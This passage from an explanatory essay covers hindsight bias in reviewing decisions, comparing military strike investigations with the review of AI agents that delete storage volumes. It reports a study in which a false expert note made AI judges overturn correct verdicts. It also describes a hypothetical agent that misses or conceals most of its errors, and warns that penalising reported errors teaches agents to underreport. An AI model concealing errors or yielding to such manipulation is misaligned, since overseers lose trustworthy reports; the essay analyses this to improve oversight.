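| Read both endings, then learned which was real | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Heard an expert put the chance at 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Judged two farmers side by side, one with each ending | Not significant | Very small | 0.49 | 0.63 |

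Having participants estimate the chance of a flood before they learned that one had happened did little to reduce the distortion. Once they learned about the flood, they gave a new and higher estimate. Estimating first worked somewhat better with a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction. This suggests that a reviewer has to settle on a final verdict, not just an estimate, before learning the outcome.

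The side-by-side comparison shows that the effect is a mistake by most people's own standards. When participants saw both farmers, about 80% gave them practically the same chance of a flood and judged them equally negligent, but only 49% wanted the same punishment for both. Most people apparently think that a death should affect the penalty but not the judgment of how careful someone was. A review of an AI agent can likewise use the loss to set the compensation but not to reach the verdict.

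The expert's figure worked well against hindsight bias, although more than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%. A smaller effect on blame remained even though the estimated risks were now about the same, which looks like outcome bias. For the storage agent, the company's track record can take the place of the expert's figure. It shows that 20 of 100 comparable volumes were in use, a figure that was the same before and after the deletion. But Kneer and Skoczeń warn that a figure with this much influence needs careful handling. A company's own expert could get almost any agent acquitted by putting the risk at 0.1%.

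These were American online volunteers reading short stories, and a trained investigator with a long file may behave differently.

### What an outcome can prove

A reviewer who ignores outcomes altogether overcorrects, because a result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew or intended. But it is hard to work out how much a result proves, and the Yugoslavia tribunal ran into serious problems with this in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina.

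In August 1995 Gotovina's forces shelled Knin, the capital of a breakaway Serb region, and several other towns. The trial judges could not know directly what the gunners had aimed at, so they inferred it from where the shells landed. They assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a known military target had been meant for it, and they took impacts farther away as evidence that the artillery was firing at civilian areas. They convicted Gotovina in 2011, partly on this basis, and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

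The appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2012 and acquitted him by three votes to two. All five agreed that the trial judges had no evidential basis for choosing 200 metres. The majority also held that the distant impacts did not rule out fire at moving military targets, such as vehicles.

The trial judges needed to know how often lawful fire misses by that much. Suppose an army fires 1,000 shells at military targets, and 50 land more than 200 metres away. If 5% of such shells normally miss by that distance, lawful fire would produce about 50 such impacts. If only 0.5% do, it would produce about five, and the other 45 need an explanation. *The conduct of hostilities attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) similarly argues that the results of an attack are relevant evidence of a violation but should seldom be treated as conclusive.

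A commander applies the law before an attack, when he cannot yet know the results. Nasu (2025) calls this the operational application of the law, which relies on training and supervision, and contrasts it with the adjudicative application. A court that reasons mainly from results is therefore using evidence the commander could not have had. It can legitimately use that evidence to find out what he aimed at, but not to decide how risky the attack looked to him.

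How much an outcome adds to a reviewer's judgment also depends on what other evidence the reviewer has. Suppose a company keeps no decision records. Nine in ten of its deletions are careful, and these destroy live data 1% of the time. The rest are careless and destroy live data 20% of the time. After a loss, the chance that the deletion was careless rises from 10% to 0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.009), or 69%, so without other evidence the loss is a good reason to suspect carelessness. But if the company had kept a record showing that the agent found three tickets and opened none, the reviewer would already know how careful the agent was, and the loss would add nothing to that knowledge.

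The loss should also have little effect on the reviewer's estimate of the risk. The company had 20 mistakes in 100 comparable cases. One more makes 21 in 101, which raises the observed rate from 20% to 20.8%. A reviewer whose estimate jumps to 60% after hearing about the quarterly report is giving one result far too much weight.

Outcomes are most useful as a reason to look for evidence. The deaths in Minab prompted journalists to examine old satellite images, and the fence and sports field in those images are evidence of what anyone could have seen before the strike. The deaths themselves do not establish what the planners could have known about the building.

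### AI models as reviewers

A company whose agents make thousands of decisions will want AI models to do much of the reviewing. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether such models show hindsight bias. The experiment used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, the prompt told it that one outcome had happened and asked how likely that outcome would have seemed from the situation alone. Some of these prompts also told the model to set the outcome aside.

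The table shows the average change from the estimate made without the outcome, in percentage points. A positive number means the event looked more predictable afterwards. Jhang separately reports the effect of dropping the instruction, and adding that effect to the first column gives the second.

| Model | With an instruction to ignore the outcome | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
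| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

Without the instruction, three of the models moved by almost 50 points. Part of this may be a misunderstanding, because a model that has just been told something happened may read the question as whether it happened. Sonnet and the high-effort version of Gemini Flash hardly needed the instruction. A company can't assume its reviewing model is one of these, but it can cheaply run the same test to find out.

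With the instruction, none of the models showed the usual bias, and most slightly overcorrected. Fischhoff's volunteers could not avoid the bias when he asked them to. Jhang does not identify the cause of the overcorrection, and the situations come from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A model that overcorrects could be a little too lenient after a disaster because it underestimates the risk.

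The way a reviewer asks for the estimate matters too. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b went from no shift to a shift of +6.2 points, even though it was told to ignore the outcome. Jhang tested only probability estimates, not judgments of blame, so a model could pass this test and still have outcome bias.

An AI reviewer may also abandon a correct verdict because someone else disagrees. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another agent had completed its task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without it. In one example, an agent had to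 move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent, because the note said that some requirements were unmet.

More checking did not solve the problem. The two Claude models tested as judges overturned their own correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they investigated longer. In 67% to 75% of these reversals, the judge had stated the right conclusion in its own words before deferring to the expert. On four of the five task sets, judges were easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. Newer models have replaced these judges, so the percentages may be out of date, but the weakness is worth testing for in any model that reviews agents.

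The false note contained a verdict, whereas a reviewer of the storage agent is more likely to see an outcome, but the two often arrive together. An incident report entitled "Wrongful deletion of finance data" contains both. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues also found that telling the judge there was an error swayed it far more than asking it to check for one. A company should therefore ask the judge "Did the agent open the tickets?" rather than tell it that the agent failed to open them. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but never eliminated them, and they also made the judge ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

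### A procedure for the review

The surest protection is a reviewer who never learns the outcome. Someone else has to prepare the file, and that person usually knows the outcome and might select whatever makes the loss look predictable. They should therefore hand over the complete decision record up to the moment of the decision, not extracts. This takes an extra person's time, perhaps a few hours for each case. An AI reviewer with search tools also needs a copy of the company's systems from that moment, because it could find the owner's complaint on the live system within seconds.

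An organisation cannot hide an outcome that has been in the newspapers, but it can sometimes disguise the case. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets receive slightly altered versions of the reports available before the surprise attack of October 1973 and have to estimate the chance of war. Year after year, they fail to predict it. This account comes from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, not from a controlled study. The cadets might also be repeating the original analysts' mistakes, and if so, their failure would not show that those mistakes were reasonable.

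A reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong, since nobody orders a review of a routine success. The company should therefore mix in similar decisions that ended well. The side-by-side comparison in the flood experiments supports this, although those two cases differed only in their endings, while real cases differ in other ways too. Adding four successful decisions to every failure makes the review about five times as expensive. That may be too much for a human panel, but an AI reviewer can do it at little cost. The extra cases will also reveal some careless decisions that ended well only by luck.

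Before opening any file, the reviewer should write down the standard, including the required certainty and the checks a competent administrator would make. The evidence for this step is mixed. *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions* (1995) tested whether clear norms would make Israeli officers less sensitive to results. They did so only when the officers read about the case and said what they themselves would do, not when they evaluated the decision-maker. The study of probable cause is more encouraging. Writing down the standard is worth doing even if the psychological benefit is small, because it takes perhaps half an hour and stops the reviewer from raising the standard after a disaster.

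Some reviewers will know the outcome whatever the company does. They should consider how else events could have gone, as participants in the flood study did when they read both endings. Kneer and Skoczeń supplied the alternative ending themselves, so whoever prepares the file should also add one, in a few lines, so that the reviewer doesn't have to imagine it. The outcome's effect on blame shrank but did not disappear in the flood story, so this remedy is weaker than not knowing the outcome.

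Running comparable AI systems many times on the same inputs also helps, because those inputs don't include the outcome and so hindsight can't affect the systems' decisions. The computing for twenty runs on each of five systems usually costs little, but someone has to build a copy of the environment in which a deletion does no damage. The systems may well disagree, as did the human experts whom Statman and colleagues surveyed on proportionality. Disagreement suggests that the case was difficult.

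### The storage example with the outcome hidden

Suppose the reviewer receives four files about deletions, none of which reveals whether the deleted volume was in use. The written standard requires the agent to be 99.0% certain, to open any relevant tickets, and to ask the owner unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.1%. Each file describes several ways the deletion might have ended. The volume could have been left over from an old test, held a copy of data stored elsewhere, or been the only source for a report.

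In the original case, the agent deleted the volume at 95% with three tickets unopened. The company has run five comparable systems twenty times each on the same inputs, and in 83 of the 100 runs the system opened the tickets or wrote to the owner. The reviewer records that the deletion was unreasonable, and records a verdict on each of the other files, before anyone reveals the outcomes.

| What the agent did | Verdict before the outcome | Outcome | Final verdict |
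|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted at 95%, with three tickets unopened | Unreasonable | In use, $20,000 lost | Unreasonable |
| Did the same with another volume | Unreasonable | Unused, $200 gained | Unreasonable |
| Read every ticket, then deleted at 99.95%, a figure backed by 6,000 similar cases without an error | Reasonable | In use, $20,000 lost | Reasonable |
| Asked the owner, then deleted | Reasonable | Unused, $180 gained | Reasonable |

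A reviewer who knew the outcomes would be most likely to misjudge the second and third files. Nobody complains about the second deletion, so a company that investigates only losses would never examine it. The third agent did everything the standard required but lost as much money as the first, because its deletion was one of the roughly 1 in 2,000 that destroy live data even at 99.95%.

After learning the outcomes, the reviewer may reopen a verdict only because of evidence that was available to the agent when it acted. Suppose the owner in the third case complains that the volume's settings contained the note "Needed every March". If the agent could have read the settings before the deletion, whoever prepared the case file should have included them, and the reviewer should reconsider the case and record why. The reviewer should then check the settings in the other three cases, including the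 two that ended well. If the owner added the note the day after the deletion, the verdict stands, but the company still owes that owner the same help recovering the data as it owes the owner in the first case.

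## When repeated errors stop being reasonable

An agent that reads every ticket and deletes a volume when it has good grounds for being 99.95% certain that the volume is unused passes the review, even if the volume turns out to be in use. If the company's agents wrongly delete twelve volumes this way in a month, a reviewer who sees each case separately may pass all twelve. A reviewer who read all twelve together would suspect that the 99.95% figure was wrong, or that the agents shared a fault the company should have corrected.

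Armies have the same problem. In 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her daughter. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a secret investigation found faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigator still cleared the team because the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. That may be fair to the team, but somebody had given the job to inexperienced people, and the next such team will probably make similar mistakes.

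In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale use the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and "systemic" collateral damage. In a genuine accident, nobody wanted civilians to die or could reasonably have foreseen that they would. Collateral damage is systemic if an organisation's practices make such deaths predictably recur. Each person involved in a drone strike usually has only some of the relevant information, so reviewers who look at individuals can easily conclude that nobody was at fault.

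### More than 1,300 casualty assessments

The most detailed evidence of recurring errors comes from US military files. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 military assessments of reports that air strikes in Iraq and Syria harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan, a journalist, had sued the Pentagon to get the assessments. The military judged just over 200 of the reports "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and about 1,100 "non-credible".

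Khan and Oona Hathaway, a law professor, read the credible cases with their research assistants to find out what had gone wrong. They also drew on Khan's reporting for the New York Times at the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others.

| Failure | In the military's credible cases | At the sites the New York Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
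| Did not notice that civilians were there | About 20% of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Set off a second explosion, such as a weapons store | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | Over half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |

In the most common failure in the military's files, someone walks into view after the bomb is released. This is also the easiest failure to excuse, because nobody can call the bomb back. A camera pointed at the target will record it, but won't show a family inside the building. The military relied almost entirely on video, and its officials visited the site in only one of the 1,300 cases. The files therefore made the errors look more like bad luck than they were.

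Some mistakes were nearly identical to earlier ones. After a strike in Ramadi in November 2015, reviewers realised that a "heavy object" someone had dragged into a building was a small person, probably a child. After a strike in Manbij eight months later, analysts concluded that two "objects" carried by fleeing men were potentially a child and an infant. The first mistake might be forgivable, but by the time of the second, the analysts' trainers could have warned them about it.

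Other errors came from the way staff prepared strikes. Before Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, American planners expected no civilian deaths, but as many as 70 civilians died. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to get the casualty estimate low enough for approval, and that this was standard practice. The commander could say he had relied on the staff's estimate, even if they blamed him for demanding a low one.

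The military did little to learn from these cases. It fully investigated just under 12% of the credible ones, and its assessment forms had no boxes for causes, which made the causes hard to count. In November 2016 a task force bombed a suspected explosives factory near Raqqa that was more likely a cotton gin. The assessors advised against a full investigation because they thought it would yield no new lessons. Hathaway and Khan conclude that some of the errors were the predictable result of this failure to learn.

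Their records cover alleged harm, not all strikes, so they can't provide an error rate or show how many mistakes a more careful air force would have made. The evidence that the same causes recurred without being corrected is much stronger, because most of it comes from the military itself.

### Honest errors in a large war

Defenders of armed forces reply that any large war produces honest mistakes. The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites an Airwars estimate of more than 91,000 American air strikes in the first 20 years of the war on terror. If only one strike in 1,000 had gone wrong through honest error, that would still be more than 91 strikes. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the law allows mistakes as long as they are reasonable.

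Not every civilian death is an error. As War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* points out, an attack may be lawful even if the attacker is certain that civilians will die.

This is a good reply to someone who only counts deaths, but it doesn't explain why the same causes keep recurring. Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals for reform without Khan, accepts that the "fog of war" makes some errors inevitable but adds that many of the reported strikes did not take place under such pressure. A careful air force would also make mistakes, but each kind should become rarer after it identified the cause, and a reviewer can check whether that happened.

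### Early AI targeting in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which tries to find such a pattern in AI-assisted strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven there according to the journalist Katrina Manson, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the last row is calculated.

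| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

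Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer had to meet the "near certainty" standard. More junior commanders could approve them, and the military relied more on contractors. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as a strike that killed three civilian men on 12 November 2017, some weeks before Maven arrived. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that Airwars may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

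The title of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate but could lead readers to think that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. Learning more would require comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it. The military may not know either, since Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not record the use of AI in individual strikes.

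Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows how hard it is to decide what to count. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was to treat it as a threat, which a count of Maven's detection errors would leave out.

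### Faults that every copy shares

If one of forty administrators misreads a log, a colleague may notice, because they have different bad habits. Forty copies of one AI model will probably misread it in the same way, so a copy that checks another's work is likely to approve the mistake. Using a different model as the checker may not help much. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually agreed about whether a task would succeed, and when they agreed, they were usually wrong.

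Copies also work quickly. An administrator who deletes ten volumes a week needs almost two years to reach 1,000, and will hear from angry owners long before then. Forty copies that each delete 25 volumes a day reach that number in one day, perhaps before any owner notices.

A company can run the same model on the same case again, which an army can't do with a tired analyst. It can also correct every copy at once by changing the instructions. A company therefore has less excuse than an army for letting a known error happen again, although a bad correction will reach every copy too.

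### Twelve errors in 1,000 deletions

Suppose the company's agents delete 1,000 volumes, each at a claimed certainty of 99.5%. (They should have asked the owners first, but the company let them skip the question.) If the claim is accurate, the expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The actual number will vary, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least k errors is:

P(at least k) = Σ C(1000, j) × 0.005ʲ × 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for every j from k to 1,000

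Here C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j deletions go wrong.

| Errors | Chance of at least that many if 99.5% is accurate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.5% |

Seven or eight errors could easily be bad luck, but twelve are hard to explain that way. Twelve errors also turn an expected gain of $99,000 into a loss of $42,400. The 0.5% measures how surprising twelve errors would be if the agents' claim were true, not the probability that the claim is true.

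Errors that share a cause are not independent. Suppose every error comes from a fault that affects six volumes at once, and such faults occur on average five times in 6,000 deletions. The long-run error rate is still 0.5%, so the 99.5% claim is accurate. But about 20% of batches of 1,000 have twelve or more errors, and about 43% have none, compared with 0.7% if errors were independent. Shared faults therefore make both bad and clean batches weaker evidence about the agents' reliability.

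The reviewer should therefore sort the errors by cause before drawing a conclusion from the total. Suppose nine of the twelve volumes were lost because the activity log records when someone changes a file but not when someone reads one, so a volume that staff consult every day looks idle. If 60 of the 1,000 deleted volumes were read but never changed, 15% of those deletions were errors, compared with only 0.3% of the rest. The reviewer can check the cause by telling the model about the gap in the log and replaying the nine cases. If the model now writes to the owners, the gap probably caused the errors.

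A shared cause for the errors makes it less likely that the agents' judgment is poor in general, but it doesn't excuse the company, which may have known about the log for weeks.

### Past errors as available information

Once an organisation knows about an error, or could have discovered it with reasonable effort, that error becomes part of the information reasonably available for its next decision. A reviewer can take the error into account without relying on hindsight, because it had already happened when that decision was made. For example, if a log's documentation doesn't mention a gap in the log and a competent administrator would not have known about it, the first error can still be reasonable even though the fourth is not.

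| Wrong deletion | What the company knew by then | Whose decision was unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Nothing about the gap | Nobody's |
| 4 March | One owner had complained the day before, and an engineer was looking into it | Probably nobody's |
| 20 March | The engineer had found the cause on 6 March, but the agents carried on as before | The company's |
| 2 April | The agents' instructions had included a warning since 21 March | The agent's |

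The agent that made the mistake on 20 March could not have known about the earlier ones unless someone had told it. As errors accumulate, responsibility therefore moves from the agent to the deployer, and often to the developer as well. If fifty companies each lose one volume because of the log, each sees an isolated accident. Only the developer could see all fifty, and it can't use not knowing about them as an excuse if it gave its customers no way to report them.

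It is less clear that the law of war contains such a duty. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) derives one from the duty of constant care, which Margulies thinks applies to a state's whole military and not just to the people planning an attack. In his example, planners have only blurry video because of poor supply management. They are at fault only if a reasonable commander would have found the video too blurry to tell fighters from civilians, but the state should have fixed its supply system.

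Hathaway relies instead on the duty of states to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions. She admits that the law still focuses mainly on individual events. The article only raises the question of whether those who use AI must detect and fix its mistakes. A company can put that duty in its own rules and contracts without waiting for lawyers to settle the question.

Hathaway also suggests that states compare the civilian harm they expected with the harm they caused, and adjust later estimates accordingly. At present, she writes, the "slate is wiped clean after every strike". In a simple version of her proposal, an army that expected 20 civilian deaths in a year and caused 60 would triple its next estimates, so a strike expected to kill 5 civilians would be counted as killing 15.

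The idea is attractive, but one disaster can dominate the ratio. In March 2017 an American strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the planners had not known about and killed more than 100 civilians. As with the storage agents, separating the errors by cause first would be better.

### When to pause or retrain

Waiting for twelve errors is too slow when the agents work quickly. Three errors in the first 100 deletions would be suspicious, since that happens only about 1.4% of the time if the 99.5% figure is correct. Whatever the total, the company should pause a kind of deletion as soon as a second error has the same cause, even if it doesn't yet understand the fault.

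Pausing the storage agents for a week, which holds up 250 deletions, costs less than $1,000 at about 55 cents a day for each volume. One wrong deletion costs $20,000. If the company applies the twelve-error test to 200 batches a year, it should expect about one false alarm, which it can afford.

A pause can do harm when the work is urgent or when the people who take over are worse at it. If administrators working by hand destroy live data in 2% of deletions, stopping all the agents would increase the losses. The company should then stop the agents only from deleting read-only volumes. An army could likewise refuse to act on one unreliable kind of evidence without switching off its whole system.

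Retraining makes sense if the model keeps making the mistake after someone has warned it about the log. Otherwise it is simpler to correct the log or the instructions. The company should test a retrained model on read-only volumes it has never seen, because it may have learned only the nine that went wrong. The retrained model also needs a new track record, and a claim of 99.5% accuracy requires about 600 independent deletions without an error.

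### Agents that report more of their errors

All these triggers depend on someone finding the errors. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, whereas the military has confirmed five deaths. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties there and found two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). In 2025 the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. Anyone relying on its published reports would then see fewer errors, even if the actual number had not fallen.

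A company that counts only reported errors would make the same mistake. Suppose agent A and agent B each delete 1,000 volumes. A rechecks its work and reports 11 errors, while B reports 4. The company asks every owner and finds that A made 12 errors and B made 15. B looked much better only because it had missed or concealed most of its errors. Asking all 2,000 owners costs $40,000, as much as two wrong deletions. A random sample would be cheaper but less precise.

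The company should score both agents on the errors the audit found, and give agent A credit for reporting 11 of its 12. If it lowers an agent's score for every error the agent reports, and then trains the agent on those scores, it will teach the agent to report less. An error the agent hid should lower its score more than one it disclosed. Hathaway's ratio has a similar weakness, because an army that searched carefully for its victims would have to raise its estimates, while one that never looked would not.

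Hathaway wants an independent unit, not the one that carried out the strike, to investigate civilian casualties. She also suggests disciplining people who fail to keep adequate records of strikes. Armies may accept this more readily than punishment for bad strikes, because they fear such punishment would make soldiers hesitate when they need to act. The company could similarly count any deletion without a complete decision record as an error until an audit shows otherwise.
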